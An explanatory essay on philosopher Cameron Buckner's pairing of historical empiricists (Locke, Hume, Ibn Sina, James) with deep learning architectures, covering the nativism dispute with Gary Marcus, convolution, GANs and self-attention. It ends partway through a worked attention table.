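# Cameron Buckner's use of historical empiricists as design guides for deep learning

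## The dispute over innate knowledge in machines, and Buckner's answer to it

Cameron Buckner is a philosopher of animal cognition and artificial intelligence who taught at the University of Houston until 2024 and now holds a chair at the University of Florida. According to PhilPeople's *Cameron Buckner*, he started out in logic-based AI, and the gap between classical models of reasoning and how people and animals actually solve problems led him to philosophy. In *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* (Oxford University Press, 2023), Buckner treats older philosophers such as John Locke and David Hume as theorists of mental faculties, meaning general abilities such as perception, memory and imagination. He thinks their theories help explain what deep neural networks do, and that engineers could draw on these theories to design new networks.

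A deep neural network is a program made of many layers of simple units. Each unit adds up the numbers it receives from the layer below, weighting some more heavily than others, and passes on a result. During training, a learning rule makes small adjustments to these weights over many examples to reduce the network's errors. A network can learn to recognize cats this way without anyone programming in a description of what a cat looks like.

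Engineers have to decide what a network contains before training starts, and this decision raises an old dispute about the human mind. Nativists hold that learning needs innate concepts, or innate learning systems that each serve one subject, such as faces or grammar. Empiricists hold that the mind starts with no innate ideas and gets its concepts from experience.

### From Aristotle's tablet to AlphaGo Zero

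The empiricists' favourite image is a blank writing surface. Aristotle, in *De Anima*, his treatise on the soul from the fourth century BC, compared the mind to a tablet "on which as yet nothing actually stands written". He was addressing a narrower puzzle than the one the image later stood for, and the passage does not mention infants. The puzzle was that things that act on each other seem to need something in common, so it is unclear how objects could act on a mind that shares nothing with them. Aristotle answered that the mind is potentially everything it can think, but actually nothing until it thinks.

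Buckner traces the image of the mind as a blank slate to the wax tablets of the Greek schools, which students blanked by melting the surface. He follows it through Ibn Sina and Thomas Aquinas to Locke and Hume, by which time it was a standard picture of the newborn mind. Locke used the image of white paper. Alan Turing, writing about machine intelligence in 1950, used a notebook from the stationer's, with "rather little mechanism and lots of blank sheets".

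In October 2017, *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, a paper in *Nature* from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go *tabula rasa* (Latin for "blank tablet"). Buckner's manuscript attributes the phrase to AlphaZero, a later program that also played chess and shogi. AlphaGo Zero's network starts with no knowledge of Go and plays against itself, using a search algorithm to look ahead. Training adjusts the network to predict the program's moves and the eventual winner. The program then uses the improved network in its search, and the cycle repeats (Silver and Hassabis, *AlphaGo Zero*, 2017). After three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

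### Marcus's formula

Gary Marcus, a nativist psychologist at New York University, thought the Latin badly overstated. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, proposed treating cognition as a function of four variables:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here *a* stands for innate algorithms, *r* for innate formats for representing things, *k* for innate knowledge and *e* for experience. In a true blank slate, *r* and *k* would be zero, *a* would be a bare minimum, such as a rule for adjusting connections after a reward, and everything else would come from *e*. Marcus takes this to be essentially what Locke believed.

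AlphaGo Zero is far from those settings. DeepMind's programmers gave it the rules, the layout of the board, and Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that explores sequences of moves and keeps statistics on their outcomes. They also gave it a sampling routine that exploits the symmetry of Go positions under rotation and reflection. They left that routine out when AlphaZero played chess, because chess positions lack this symmetry. Marcus points out that someone who knew the games presumably made that choice.

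Marcus also compared AlphaGo Zero with an earlier DeepMind system for Atari video games. The Atari system had no rules, no tree search and no representation of any particular game beyond the pixels, the score and the joystick moves, so it was much closer to a blank slate. Marcus suspected that it would fail at Go, and inferred that AlphaGo Zero owed part of its strength to its additional innate structure, but he had no test of the Atari system on Go to confirm this. He also acknowledged that, as far as he knew, nobody had searched systematically for the kinds of innate knowledge that help most across many problems.

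Marcus had his own list of ten candidates for innate knowledge or abilities, including representations of objects, causality, a capacity for cost-benefit analysis and translational invariance. He debated Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, in New York in October 2017. When the moderator, David Chalmers, pressed LeCun on the list, LeCun replied that none of the ten had to be innate. Few engineers had thought about the question. When Chalmers searched the web for "nativism AI" a few weeks before the debate, Google suggested a different search term.

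### Innate faculties without innate ideas

Buckner objects to the zeros in the formula. A mind with no structure would learn nothing from experience, and he finds almost no influential empiricist who thought otherwise. Even the behaviourists, the twentieth-century psychologists who explained behaviour through conditioning and refused to theorise about inner mental states, had to assume innate drives, reflexes and biases of attention for conditioning to begin.

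Locke and Hume assumed that the mind has innate faculties. When Locke called the mind white paper, he meant that it starts without ideas. He took for granted that people are born able to receive ideas, store them in memory and combine them. Buckner calls this position origin empiricism, the view that ideas come from experience while the general faculties that work on them may be innate.

Critics have often denied empiricists this second allowance. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who wrote a well-known attack on neural networks in 1988, accused Hume of "cheating" when he appealed to the imagination, because a philosopher who explains thought by association was not entitled to do so. Buckner answers that Hume's founding claim, the Copy Principle, concerns only ideas. It holds that all our simple ideas first arise from simple sensory impressions, and does not require the imagination itself to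 be learned. Buckner is surely right about the wording.

He then revises the principle. On a literal reading of Hume, an idea duplicates an impression. Buckner's Transformation Principle holds instead that the mind's simple concepts first arise from "systematic, domain-general transformations of sensory impressions". For example, a network layer can transform the brightness of every point in a picture into a map of the edges. At the start, such operations must not favour any one subject, such as faces or biological kinds, but learning can specialise them later. Buckner believes that Locke and Hume always had more than rote copying in mind, and he offers the revision for clarity. It allows the empiricist far more machinery than copying would, limited only by the requirement that the transformations be domain-general.

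### How many innate resources, and how specific

The remaining question is how many innate concepts and learning systems a mind needs and how domain-specific they are. Buckner takes this question from the philosophers Stephen Laurence and Eric Margolis. He measures specificity by the range of inputs a system responds to, so an innate fly detector that only makes the tongue shoot out is highly specific, while a memory that can store any experience is general.

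This gives a continuum rather than two camps. Buckner puts a radical reading of *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by the AI researcher Rich Sutton, at the empiricist end. Sutton looked back over seventy years of work on chess, Go, speech and vision, and found that researchers kept building in their own knowledge of the subject. This helped for a while, but general methods of search and learning overtook it once computing power had grown enough. Plato and Fodor are at the opposite end, holding that nearly every simple concept is innate, even CARBURETOR. Fodor's claim is less extreme than it sounds, because he thought the mind starts with symbolic placeholders that experience triggers and fills in. Noam Chomsky's theory of universal grammar, in its more expansive versions, posited perhaps hundreds of innate principles and parameters for language alone. The psychologists Elizabeth Spelke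 and Susan Carey are much nearer the empiricists, since their "core knowledge" consists of a handful of broad concepts such as OBJECT, AGENT and NUMBER. In the Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 142 Cameron Buckner* (2022), Buckner described the history as a negotiation in which empiricists had already bargained the nativists down from a multitude of innate ideas to that handful.

Sutton's essay is milder than the position it represents on this scale. Sutton grants that modern vision networks keep convolution and certain invariances, and he wants people to build in "meta-methods" that can discover structure for themselves. Buckner also doubts that Sutton meant the extreme version. But Sutton does warn against "building in how we think we think", which bears on Buckner's whole project because a list of faculties that philosophers drew up by considering their own minds could be an example of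 that. Buckner takes a test for new structure from the essay: an addition to a network is worth having if it lets the network turn more computation into better performance.

### One bias, two descriptions

Translation invariance shows how much the dispute depends on what counts as innate. Many image networks contain convolutional layers, which apply the same small pattern detector at every position in the picture. A network that has learned to spot an eye in one corner can then spot it in any other without relearning it for each location.

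Marcus regards convolution as innate knowledge, and LeCun's own defence of it in 1989 supports him. LeCun argued that a system generalises well only if its designers build in "some a priori knowledge about the task".

Buckner calls convolution an inductive bias, a built-in feature that makes a learning system favour some patterns over others, and he insists that it is domain-general. It probably makes learning more efficient wherever the data have group structure, which is roughly a family of changes, such as shifts, that one can combine and undo. A word can start a second later in a sound recording and still be the same word, just as a cat can move across a photograph and still be a cat. Buckner compares this bias with the innate ideas of space that Descartes and Leibniz thought we have, which they believed contain practically the whole of Euclidean geometry. Convolution implies much less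 about space and also applies to many other domains.

Much of this dispute is over which side can claim convolution. Marcus and Buckner agree that programmers built it in. Marcus counts as innate whatever a system has independently of learning, and he says explicitly that his variables cover both domain-general and domain-specific items. For Buckner, only domain-specific items count against empiricism. By that standard, AlphaGo Zero is a mixed case. Its tree search is compatible with empiricism, provided that it works equally well on many other problems. Buckner concedes that the convolutional settings DeepMind chose to suit Go are "more suspect", though he adds that the layers have to be some size. The rules of Go and the rotation routine, which Marcus also listed, look clearly domain-specific.

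### The DoGMA

Buckner calls his proposal the new empiricist DoGMA, short for Domain General Modular Architecture. The name is a joke on the "two dogmas of empiricism" that the philosopher W. V. Quine attacked in 1951. It is also a reminder that the view is a hypothesis its holders should drop if the evidence turns against it. The DoGMA prohibits any appeal to innate ideas or concepts, and is committed to deriving domain-specific abstract knowledge from experience through several active, cooperating faculties that have only domain-general biases. For an engineer, this means building a system from semi-independent network modules, each with its own wiring pattern or learning rule and each doing the work of one faculty.

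Buckner takes the term "module" from Fodor but changes its meaning. A module in Fodor's sense handles one kind of input and cannot draw on what the rest of the mind knows. Buckner's modules accept almost any kind of input and can draw on information from one another. Like Fodor's, each performs its own operation, shares more information internally than with its neighbours, and has a fixed architecture. They need not correspond to separate regions of the brain.

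Buckner hopes to turn the dispute over innate knowledge into a contest. Some researchers would build agents with abstract knowledge programmed in, others would build agents with only general faculties, and they would see which agents do better or behave more like people. The kind he favors, with only general faculties, was unfinished when he wrote, as no network in 2023 had all the faculties on his list. Older modular systems such as ACT-R and Soar, which usually combine networks with hand-written rules, mostly exist as complete programs that can run on data.

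The dispute is also loosely defined. Rushing and Herrmann (2025), in their *Review of Cameron J. Buckner's From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, regret that Buckner discusses Marcus's formula but never states the DoGMA with similar precision, which would let researchers derive predictions from it. A rough translation into Marcus's notation would set *k* to zero and let *a* and *r* be arbitrarily rich, provided everything in them is domain-general. But the formula has no variable for domain-generality, which is now the main point in dispute.

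### Aristotle's part, and the recipe for each case

Besides comparing the mind to a tablet, Aristotle holds that nobody can learn or understand anything without the senses, and that the mind finds even the abstract objects of mathematics in sensible forms. In his ordering of the faculties, imagination depends on sensation, and judgement on imagination. Buckner credits Aristotle and Ibn Sina with the idea of a hierarchy in which higher faculties draw on lower ones and regulate them in turn. Aristotle's account fits neural networks only loosely in places. His powers of the soul include nutrition and appetite, and he places an active mind, "immortal and eternal", above the tablet-like one. He holds that nothing thinks without this active mind, which has no counterpart in a neural network.

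Buckner's book gives a chapter to each of five philosophers and treats them all in much the same way. He pairs a mental faculty with a philosopher who had a rich theory of it: Locke for perception, Ibn Sina for memory, Hume for imagination, William James for attention, and Sophie de Grouchy for sympathy. He works out which operation the philosopher thought the mind performs, often one the philosopher could describe but not explain. Then he looks for a network that does something similar, in many cases one whose designers had drawn the comparison themselves, and asks what it still lacks as a model of the faculty and of the brain.

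At a minimum, Buckner claims that a pairing is a proof of concept. It shows that a system with no innate concepts can extract a certain kind of knowledge from a certain kind of data. To conclude that people do it the same way, one would also have to show that the network and the brain use the same mechanism. Buckner calls current networks "slivers of rational agents" at best, and even a good pairing does not mean that the machine has an imagination or a memory in the human sense.

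## Locke on abstraction and Hume on imagination, 2018 to 2022

Buckner first paired a historical philosopher with a neural network in *Empiricism without Magic*, a 2018 paper in *Synthese* that came out five years before the book. In it, he compared Locke's account of abstraction with the networks that recognize objects in photographs. He hoped each would fill a gap in the other. Engineers knew these networks worked but had trouble explaining why, and empiricists had long relied on a faculty of abstraction without describing how it operates.

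### The general idea of a triangle

In the *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), Locke discussed the general idea of a triangle. Every triangle we have seen had particular angles and sides, but the general idea has to cover them all. Locke concluded that it must be "neither equilateral, equicrural, nor scalenon; but all and none of these at once". He added that forming it takes "some pains and skill".

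George Berkeley thought this described an impossible picture. He asked how two children could "prate together of their sugar-plums and rattles" if conversation required them to first tack together countless inconsistencies to form such ideas. Berkeley, and Hume after him, tried to do without abstract ideas. On their account, someone proving a theorem about triangles considers a particular triangle, attends only to its three-sidedness, and lets it stand for all other triangles.

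Buckner thinks Locke does not explain how the mind knows which details to drop, and that Berkeley and Hume do not explain how it finds suitable examples or can tell that a few examples represent the whole class. Hume admitted this gap and attributed the selection of examples to "a kind of magical faculty in the soul", which the word "magic" in Buckner's title refers to.

The paper sorts the older theories into four approaches, mostly with labels from the philosopher Christopher Gauker:

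- Abstraction as subtraction leaves out the features that vary between examples. This is the usual reading of Locke.
- Abstraction as composition builds a general idea out of simpler parts, such as lines and corners. Gauker finds this in Locke too.
- Abstraction as representation lets one example stand for the class, as in Berkeley and Hume.
- Abstraction as invariance keeps only what survives a set of changes. The number of coins on a table, for instance, is the same in whatever order one counts them.

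In 2018, Buckner mentions composition only in a footnote, because older three-layer networks could already do it. According to Veselý's Czech review, *Cameron J. Buckner* (2025), the book also distinguishes four types of abstraction and treats them as complementary. Strict invariance works for numbers but fails for chairs, since there is probably no visible property that all chairs share. Buckner therefore treats invariance as a matter of degree, which brings the networks into his account.

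### Filter, threshold, pool

A convolutional network repeats three simple operations. For example, a filter with the weights (-1, +1) might slide one pixel at a time along a strip of six pixels, where 0 is dark and 1 is light. At each position, it multiplies the left pixel by -1 and the right pixel by +1, then adds the results.

| Strip | Filter output | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0,0,1,1,1,1 | 0,1,0,0,0 | 1 |
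| 0,0,0,0,1,1 | 0,0,0,1,0 | 1 |
| 0,0,0,0,0,0 | 0,0,0,0,0 | 0 |

The filter gives a positive result only where dark turns to light. A threshold then passes on positive results and sets negative ones to zero. It changes nothing here, but a switch from light to dark would give -1, which the threshold would set to 0. Finally, a pooling unit passes on the largest value it receives. The edges in the first two strips are two pixels apart, yet both strips end in a 1, while the blank strip ends in a 0. The output shows that there is an edge but not where it is.

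In a real network, each pooling unit covers only a small neighbourhood, so one round of pooling tolerates only small shifts, and it takes many rounds to tolerate much larger ones. Pooling over several filters that detect edges at different angles can add tolerance to rotation, and later layers can then combine lines into corners and corners into figures.

The design also needs fewer weights. Connecting all six pixels to all five outputs separately would take 30, whereas the filter uses the same two everywhere. In principle, a three-layer network with enough units can approximate any continuous function, but Buckner points out that this does not mean anyone could train it to do a deep network's job in practice.

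Buckner calls the whole process transformational abstraction. Pictures can be treated as points in a space where similar pictures are close together. At first, a cat seen from the front may be closer to a dog seen from the front than to the same cat seen from behind. Each layer moves the points, and training adjusts the weights until the cats are grouped together, apart from the dogs. The neuroscientist James DiCarlo and colleagues compare the starting arrangement to sheets of paper crumpled into one ball, which the visual system has to unfold. Buckner defines one format as more abstract than another if it better tolerates the kinds of variation, such as pose and position, that make a given set of classification tasks harder.

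Locke's general triangle then becomes a region of this space. The region contains equilateral and scalene triangles but has no angles of its own, so "all and none" is no longer a contradiction. I think this is a good answer to Berkeley, who assumed the idea had to be a picture.

Buckner's account is less faithful to Locke. A person cannot inspect a region in a network's similarity space, and nobody forms one through effort and skill. The networks also learned from photographs that people had already labelled, so they did not have to work out for themselves which pictures belong together. Buckner says he is not seeking the best interpretation of Locke. He suggests that Locke was struggling towards a theory that needed mathematics not yet available in his time.

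Buckner's main test case was the chair. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks had complained that no vision program could find arbitrary chairs in arbitrary images, and had called this kind of abstraction the essence of intelligence. By 2018, convolutional networks could label chairs with 50 to 70% accuracy in a standard photograph collection, where chairs were the hardest of twenty categories. Buckner also used AlphaGo, the program that beat Lee Sedol, to argue that this kind of abstraction extends beyond vision. Without its tree search, AlphaGo still won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program that simulated more than 100,000 games per turn. But Buckner doubted that convolution and pooling alone could discover properties like logical validity, which would have to hold under every possible rearrangement of a domain.

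### The way back, and the differences from brains

Buckner argues that reversing the same transformations would solve Hume's problem by leading from the category back to a particular example. The strips above show the difficulty, since nobody can tell where the edge was from the maximum of 1 alone. Buckner concedes that pooling discards information and that naive reversal leaves checkerboard patterns in the picture. Engineers get around this by adding assumptions, such as that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar contrast, or by training extra layers to generate images. The deep layers do retain a surprising amount of information about pose and position, and by 2015 a network could draw plausible new chairs from many angles. But generating an example still requires added assumptions or layers that abstraction doesn't, so the two processes are somewhat less alike than Buckner's phrase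 "two sides of the same coin" suggests.

Buckner acknowledges that the networks differ from brains. Their design goes back to work on cats by David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel in 1962. They found "simple" cells that respond to an edge in one place and "complex" cells that respond to it across a wider area, and thought that two wiring patterns explained the difference. Later research confirmed the two kinds of response but found no such division in the wiring, so the networks' filter and pooling units copy a detail that turned out to be wrong.

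Adversarial examples are a more serious problem. These are pictures altered with a little carefully chosen noise, which people hardly notice but which makes the network confidently give the wrong label. The same picture often fools networks with other designs and other training data. Drawing on the book, Veselý adds that convolutional networks cannot tell a cause from a correlation and transfer poorly to data unlike their training set, while people can often generalise from a few examples.

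Buckner replies that the network and the cortex may still share a "generic mechanism", a term from the philosopher Catherine Stinson. Both would alternate a linear step, which detects a feature, with a nonlinear step, which tolerates variation in it. He sets unnatural images aside, much as linguists ignore the mistakes people make when short of oxygen when they build a theory of grammar. This is a normal way to build a model, but the more detail the comparison leaves out, the less a network's success shows about how people come to recognize chairs. If adversarial examples arise because networks and people rely on different features, that difference affects ordinary photographs too.

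### Four tasks for the imagination

Hume's magical faculty came back in Buckner, *The Debate over Deep Learning Needs More Imagination*, a 2022 blog post. By then Buckner had a longer list of things for it to do. He took the list from Jerry Fodor's *Hume Variations* (2003), where Fodor argued that rational thought requires operations that empiricists cannot explain:

1. producing examples of an abstract category for use in reasoning
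2. fusing simple ideas into new ones, such as a unicorn
3. making decisions in new situations on the basis of simulated experience
4. telling causal relations between thoughts from semantic ones

Hume assigned all four to the imagination.

For the first, Buckner turns to generative adversarial networks (GANs), which consist of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture. The discriminator estimates whether a picture is a real photograph or came from the generator. Training adjusts the generator so that the discriminator mistakes more of its pictures for photographs, while adjusting the discriminator to make fewer such mistakes. Eventually the generator can turn a new list of numbers into a convincing picture of a cat that does not exist. The generator works in the opposite direction from a recognition network, starting with an abstract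 code and filling in pose, colour and other details layer by layer.

Generating images of cats covers part of the first task. Fodor wanted examples "for use in reasoning", but a GAN doesn't use the images it generates. It also doesn't check whether they are varied enough to represent all cats, which was the difficulty with Berkeley's and Hume's triangles.

For the second task, Buckner uses the generator's input, a list of numbers that act as coordinates in what engineers call latent space. Some directions in this space correspond to recognizable features. Suppose, to simplify, that each list had two numbers, one for the angle of a chair and one for the height of its back. Moving from (0.2, 0.7) to (0.4, 0.7) would turn the chair without changing the height of its back, even if no training picture showed that chair at that angle. Adding or subtracting whole lists, number by number, can also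 produce a picture with a new combination of features.

Buckner used a digital artist's public notebook to generate images from Hume's own examples. He entered "winged horses, fiery dragons, and monstrous giants", and then the New Jerusalem with streets of gold and walls of gemstones. He published the first images it produced. They had recognizable features of what he asked for and a dreamlike quality, which he said many people find compelling.

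It was a demonstration more than an experiment, since nobody scored the images and there was no comparison. The examples were also fairly easy. Hume chose the New Jerusalem because he had never seen it, but dragons and winged horses are common in art, and the many pictures used to train the system may well have included them. Buckner's better example is from OpenAI's DALL-E, which could draw a baby radish in a tutu walking a dog.

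Imagination-Augmented Agents, which Sébastien Racanière, Théophane Weber and colleagues at DeepMind presented in 2017, is a closer match for the third task. The agent uses a learned model of its environment to predict the next frame and the reward after an action. Before moving, it runs this model several steps ahead for each available action. Another network summarises each imagined sequence, and the agent combines the summaries with its direct response to the current frame to choose a move. In the puzzle game Sokoban, where a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out, the agent can make some of its mistakes in simulation first. This fits Buckner's proposal well, because the agent learns about the particular game from experience while the method of looking ahead is general.

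The blog post names no network for the fourth task.

### Was the imagination a faculty for Hume?

The fourth task stems from Fodor's complaint that Hume doesn't distinguish between one idea causing another and one idea being part of another. The thought of lightning may cause the thought of thunder, whereas redness is part of the idea of a red apple. Demeter (2021), in *Fodor’s guide to the Humean mind*, grants that Hume never states this distinction clearly but finds that he uses it. For Hume, a cause has to come before its effect, while the colour, taste and smell of an apple are united in one idea at one time.

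Demeter also rejects the premise behind Fodor and Pylyshyn's charge of "cheating", which is that Hume meant association to explain all thought. Hume claimed only that the mind's operations depend on association "in a great measure". Demeter's best counterexample is sympathy, which turns the idea of another person's feeling into the feeling itself. It does this only for ideas of other people's mental states, and the principles of association cannot explain why. Fodor later accepted that Hume needed some innate endowment.

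So Hume was entitled to appeal to an imagination, but he still needed to explain how it works. Buckner has some sympathy with Fodor on this point, and compares Hume's appeals to the faculty to a "get out of associationism for free" card.

Scholars also disagree about whether Hume thought faculties were real parts of the mind. In *Moderate Empiricism and Machine Learning*, the book's first chapter, Buckner attributes to the Hume scholar Peter Millican the view that faculty talk is merely a "way of speaking", shorthand for more basic associative operations. Buckner sides with Demeter, who thinks Hume's faculties are like organs that an anatomist infers from their effects. If Hume inferred the faculties from observation, then using neural networks to look for them continues his project.

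Demeter's reading of Hume gives Buckner slightly less support than he needs, because it makes Hume a constructive empiricist, who wanted an account of the mind that fits the observations but did not claim that it was true. Millican (2009), in *Hume on Induction and the Faculties*, collected the relevant passages and found that Hume is also inconsistent about the imagination, sometimes treating it as a rival of the understanding and sometimes as including it. This is awkward for a plan to build one module per faculty. Buckner allows for this by saying that some faculties may turn out to be modes of others.

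Veselý thinks that Buckner overlooked one of two kinds of imagination in Hume. The first invents things such as unicorns. Some scholars also find a second kind in the *Treatise*, close to what Kant later described, which structures and completes our perceptions as we have them. Hume's explanation of why we believe that a table still exists when we look away is probably the clearest example. Veselý suggests that this second kind could enrich Buckner's Lockean account of perception, and I agree that it looks more useful to an engineer than the first.

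Veselý also finds the book too brief on belief and on causal inference, and suggests that Hume's appeal to habit might help with the networks' weakness in handling causes. I am less convinced that it would. For Hume, habit is an expectation that builds up when one thing regularly follows another, and a network that learns correlations arguably has something like it already.

### Bells, cubes and the New Jerusalem

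The most detailed criticism of GANs as the machine half of the pairing is *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver*, which a member of a 2024 conference panel on the book posted online in February 2025. The critic argues that GANs solve the wrong problem. Fodor wanted to know how a thought of a bell leads to a thought of food in someone who has often encountered the two together. The present thought of the bell contains no record of that history, so the imagination cannot retrieve it from the thought. A GAN produces a picture of a bell from the abstract category BELL, which is visualisation and does not involve food.

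The objection seems right about GANs, but it does not count against neural networks in general. A network stores its history in its weights, so past pairings of bell and food can change what the next bell triggers without changing the thought itself. The critic acknowledges in a footnote that Fodor himself described a connectionist solution. Buckner could answer the objection by choosing a different network.

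The second objection concerns the fusing of ideas. In the book, Buckner concedes that latent codes alone lack the "glue" to hold truly new combinations together. He places more hope in text-to-image systems based on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, because their pictures depend on the syntax of the prompt. The *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver* critic collected tests in which they did badly:

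- Martha Lewis and colleagues tested CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions. It scored above 92% on single phrases such as "red cube". On new combinations it managed 31.4% with two objects, such as a red cube and a blue sphere, and 0% with relations such as "cube behind cylinder".
- Colin Conwell and Tomer Ullman had people judge 1,350 images that DALL-E 2 made from descriptions of relations. On average, only 22.2% of the judgements agreed that image and description matched. A child touching a bowl was easy, and a monkey touching an iguana was hard.
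- Amita Kamath and colleagues tried arithmetic on CLIP's codes. Taking "mug on table", subtracting "mug under table" and adding "bowl under table" should land near "bowl on table", but it rarely did.

Kamath's result is most directly relevant to Buckner's argument because it tests the kind of arithmetic he relied on for the second task. Moving through latent space can rotate a chair or combine features, but in these models it did not reliably capture which object was on top.

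The scores come from studies in 2023 and early 2024, and DALL-E 2 dates from 2022, so they don't show what image generators can do in late 2026. The critic's remaining point does not depend on them. Buckner's empiricism requires a model to learn from roughly the kind of experience that people have. If engineers adjust the training data until the model gets the cubes and cylinders right, they may have a better image generator but still no explanation of how a person imagines the New Jerusalem.

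## Ibn Sina, William James and Sophie de Grouchy in the 2023 book

Apart from the cases based on Locke and Hume, Buckner's book covers memory, attention and sympathy. Veselý finds the argument that people and networks work alike strongest in the chapter on Locke and weaker in each later chapter.

### Ibn Sina's inner senses

Ibn Sina (about 980 to 1037) was a Persian philosopher and physician whom Latin readers called Avicenna. He held that people and many animals have inner senses as well as the five outer ones, and he placed them in the cavities of the brain:

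- The common sense combines what the eyes, ears and other senses deliver.
- The retentive imagination stores the resulting images.
- The compositive imagination takes stored images apart and recombines them.
- Estimation perceives what a thing means for the animal, such as danger.
- Memory stores what estimation has perceived.

A sheep runs from a wolf because it perceives the wolf's hostility, which is neither a colour nor a shape, as well as what the wolf looks like. Ibn Sina called the faculty that perceives such properties estimation, and translators usually call the properties "intentions" or "meanings". Images go into a different store, so memory in his narrow sense holds only what things mean to the animal, including whether they are harmful or helpful.

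In Veselý's summary, Buckner finds two ideas in Ibn Sina that engineers could use. New information passes through several stages as it gradually joins a wider body of knowledge, and its emotional charge affects what happens to it. Buckner sets aside the outdated anatomy. Veselý also mentions the agent's "intention". In Ibn Sina's example of a sheep and a wolf, this means the hostility that the sheep perceives in the wolf, not what the sheep plans to do.

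### A table of best results

The engineering problem in this chapter is catastrophic forgetting. When a network trains on a second task, its weights change, which often erases what it learned from the first. On Brain Inspired, Buckner described a well-known 1995 theory of how mammals avoid this. According to the theory, a fast memory system records new experiences, and a slow one gradually absorbs them, mixed with older ones.

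In 2016, Charles Blundell and colleagues at DeepMind built something like the fast system, which they called an episodic controller. It learns to play games by keeping a table of how well each action turned out in each situation. After a game, it calculates each move's return, the total reward from that move to the end, with later rewards usually counting a little less. If the table already has a return for the same action in the same situation, the controller keeps the higher one.

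In a new situation, the controller looks up the most similar stored situations for each possible action and averages their returns. If the three nearest cases for an action have returns of 4, 7 and 10, it estimates a return of 7. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate. It can therefore repeat a good strategy after one lucky game, whereas an ordinary network would need many small adjustments to its weights. In DeepMind's tests on Atari games and three-dimensional mazes, the controller found good strategies much faster than the leading methods of the time.

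Like memory in Ibn Sina's account, the controller records whether things went well or badly and applies the record to similar cases. But it could not reproduce one of Ibn Sina's examples, a dog that fears sticks because someone beat it. Suppose approaching a man with a stick once earned the controller +1, and the next time earned it -10. It would keep the +1 and go on approaching. Keeping the best result makes sense in a game where the same move reliably has the same effect, but it is a poor model of emotional memory, in which one bad experience can outweigh several good ones.

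The controller also has nothing like estimation. Its rewards come from the game's score, so it cannot detect danger before anything has happened. It compresses the screen image but otherwise lacks the series of increasingly abstract stages that Buckner values in Ibn Sina. Training on a new task would not overwrite its table, though the controller drops old entries when the table is full. DeepMind tested it on each game separately, so the results are better evidence about fast learning than about forgetting.

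### Was Ibn Sina an empiricist?

Buckner's argument requires only that Ibn Sina was an origin empiricist, and specialists generally agree that Ibn Sina denied innate ideas. The historian Dimitri Gutas goes much further, arguing that Ibn Sina traced all the principles of knowledge back to sense perception and was therefore the same kind of empiricist as Locke, more than six centuries earlier.

Kaukua (2020), in *Avicenna's Outsourced Rationalism*, agrees about the role of the senses but rejects the comparison with Locke. Locke thought we build general ideas out of simple sensations, and that these ideas may not match the real natures of things. Ibn Sina thought the nature of a thing is already complete in what we perceive. Someone who sees Socrates also sees, vaguely, a man. The mind removes what is particular to Socrates, such as his size and position, and is left with the same human form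 that exists in Socrates himself.

Ibn Sina could be so confident because he believed that an active intellect, a mind separate from any human one, gives natural things their forms. When the matter in a cat's womb is ready, the active intellect supplies the form of a cat, and anyone who sees the kitten takes in that form through the senses. Kaukua calls this "outsourced" rationalism, because the rational order of our knowledge comes from an intellect outside us and reaches us through matter and perception.

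Some of Ibn Sina's remarks fit this reading less well. He thought we count things by smell through a kind of inference, noticing that one scent has stopped while another continues. In a late collection of notes from his teaching, he said that people know only the properties of things, not their underlying realities, which sounds much like Locke. Kaukua suggests that Ibn Sina may never have worked these ideas into a new theory, and so left his successors a mixed set of ideas.

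Kaukua wrote three years before Buckner's book appeared and does not discuss Buckner. If Kaukua is right, Ibn Sina still counts as an origin empiricist, but the comparison with neural networks becomes looser, because a network, unlike the mind as Ibn Sina describes it, has no guarantee that the world comes already sorted into the right kinds.

Estimation causes Buckner more trouble. Ibn Sina held that sheep fear wolves even if they have never seen one, and he attributed this to a God-given instinct. Buckner takes his standard example of a domain-specific system from the ethologist Konrad Lorenz, who thought that certain stimuli release innate behaviour as a key opens a lock. An unlearned fear of wolves fits that description closely. Laurence and Margolis also include predators and danger among the subjects for which they think we may have innate concepts or learning systems.

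Estimation covers more than this instinct. On Kaukua's interpretation, people also use it when they see something yellow as honey, and the beaten dog's fear comes from experience. Buckner allows that animals such as insects and amphibians may depend on a few innate representations, and thinks this would not count against empiricism about human knowledge. But Ibn Sina attributed estimation to people too, and he mentioned a newborn taking the breast as another case of instinct. Buckner could treat the newborn's behavior as a reflex, which empiricists can accept, but perceiving hostility is harder to explain that way. He can still borrow the general faculty without the instincts, as long as he doesn't claim that Ibn Sina would have done the same.

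### James and self-attention

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James complained that the English empiricists had hardly noticed attention and wrote as if the mind received experience passively. "My experience is what I agree to attend to", he wrote, pointing out that most of what reaches our senses never becomes part of our experience because it doesn't interest us. Of two people on the same tour of Europe, one may come home remembering paintings and the other prices and drains.

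James thought that attending to something involves forming an idea of it in advance. A faint overtone in a musical note, for example, is easier to hear if someone first plays that tone by itself. He concluded that "the only things which we commonly see are those which we preperceive". He also distinguished attention that an interesting object attracts from attention that takes effort, as when we keep bringing our minds back to a dull book.

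Buckner pairs James with self-attention, the central operation in transformers. For each word in a text, or more exactly each token, which may be only part of a word, the network calculates three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It then combines them as follows:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

*Q*, *K* and *V* contain the queries, keys and values for all the words, and *d* is the length of each query and key. *QKᵀ* gives a score for every query and key by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. Dividing by √*d* keeps long lists from producing very large scores. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the network uses these weights to average the values.

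This example uses the word "it" in "the dog ate because it was hungry". To keep the example small, we assume that *d* is 4, that "it" is compared with only three other words, and that each value is a single number.

| Word | Query times key | Divided by √4 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | 10 |
| ate | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | 20 |
| because | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 30 |

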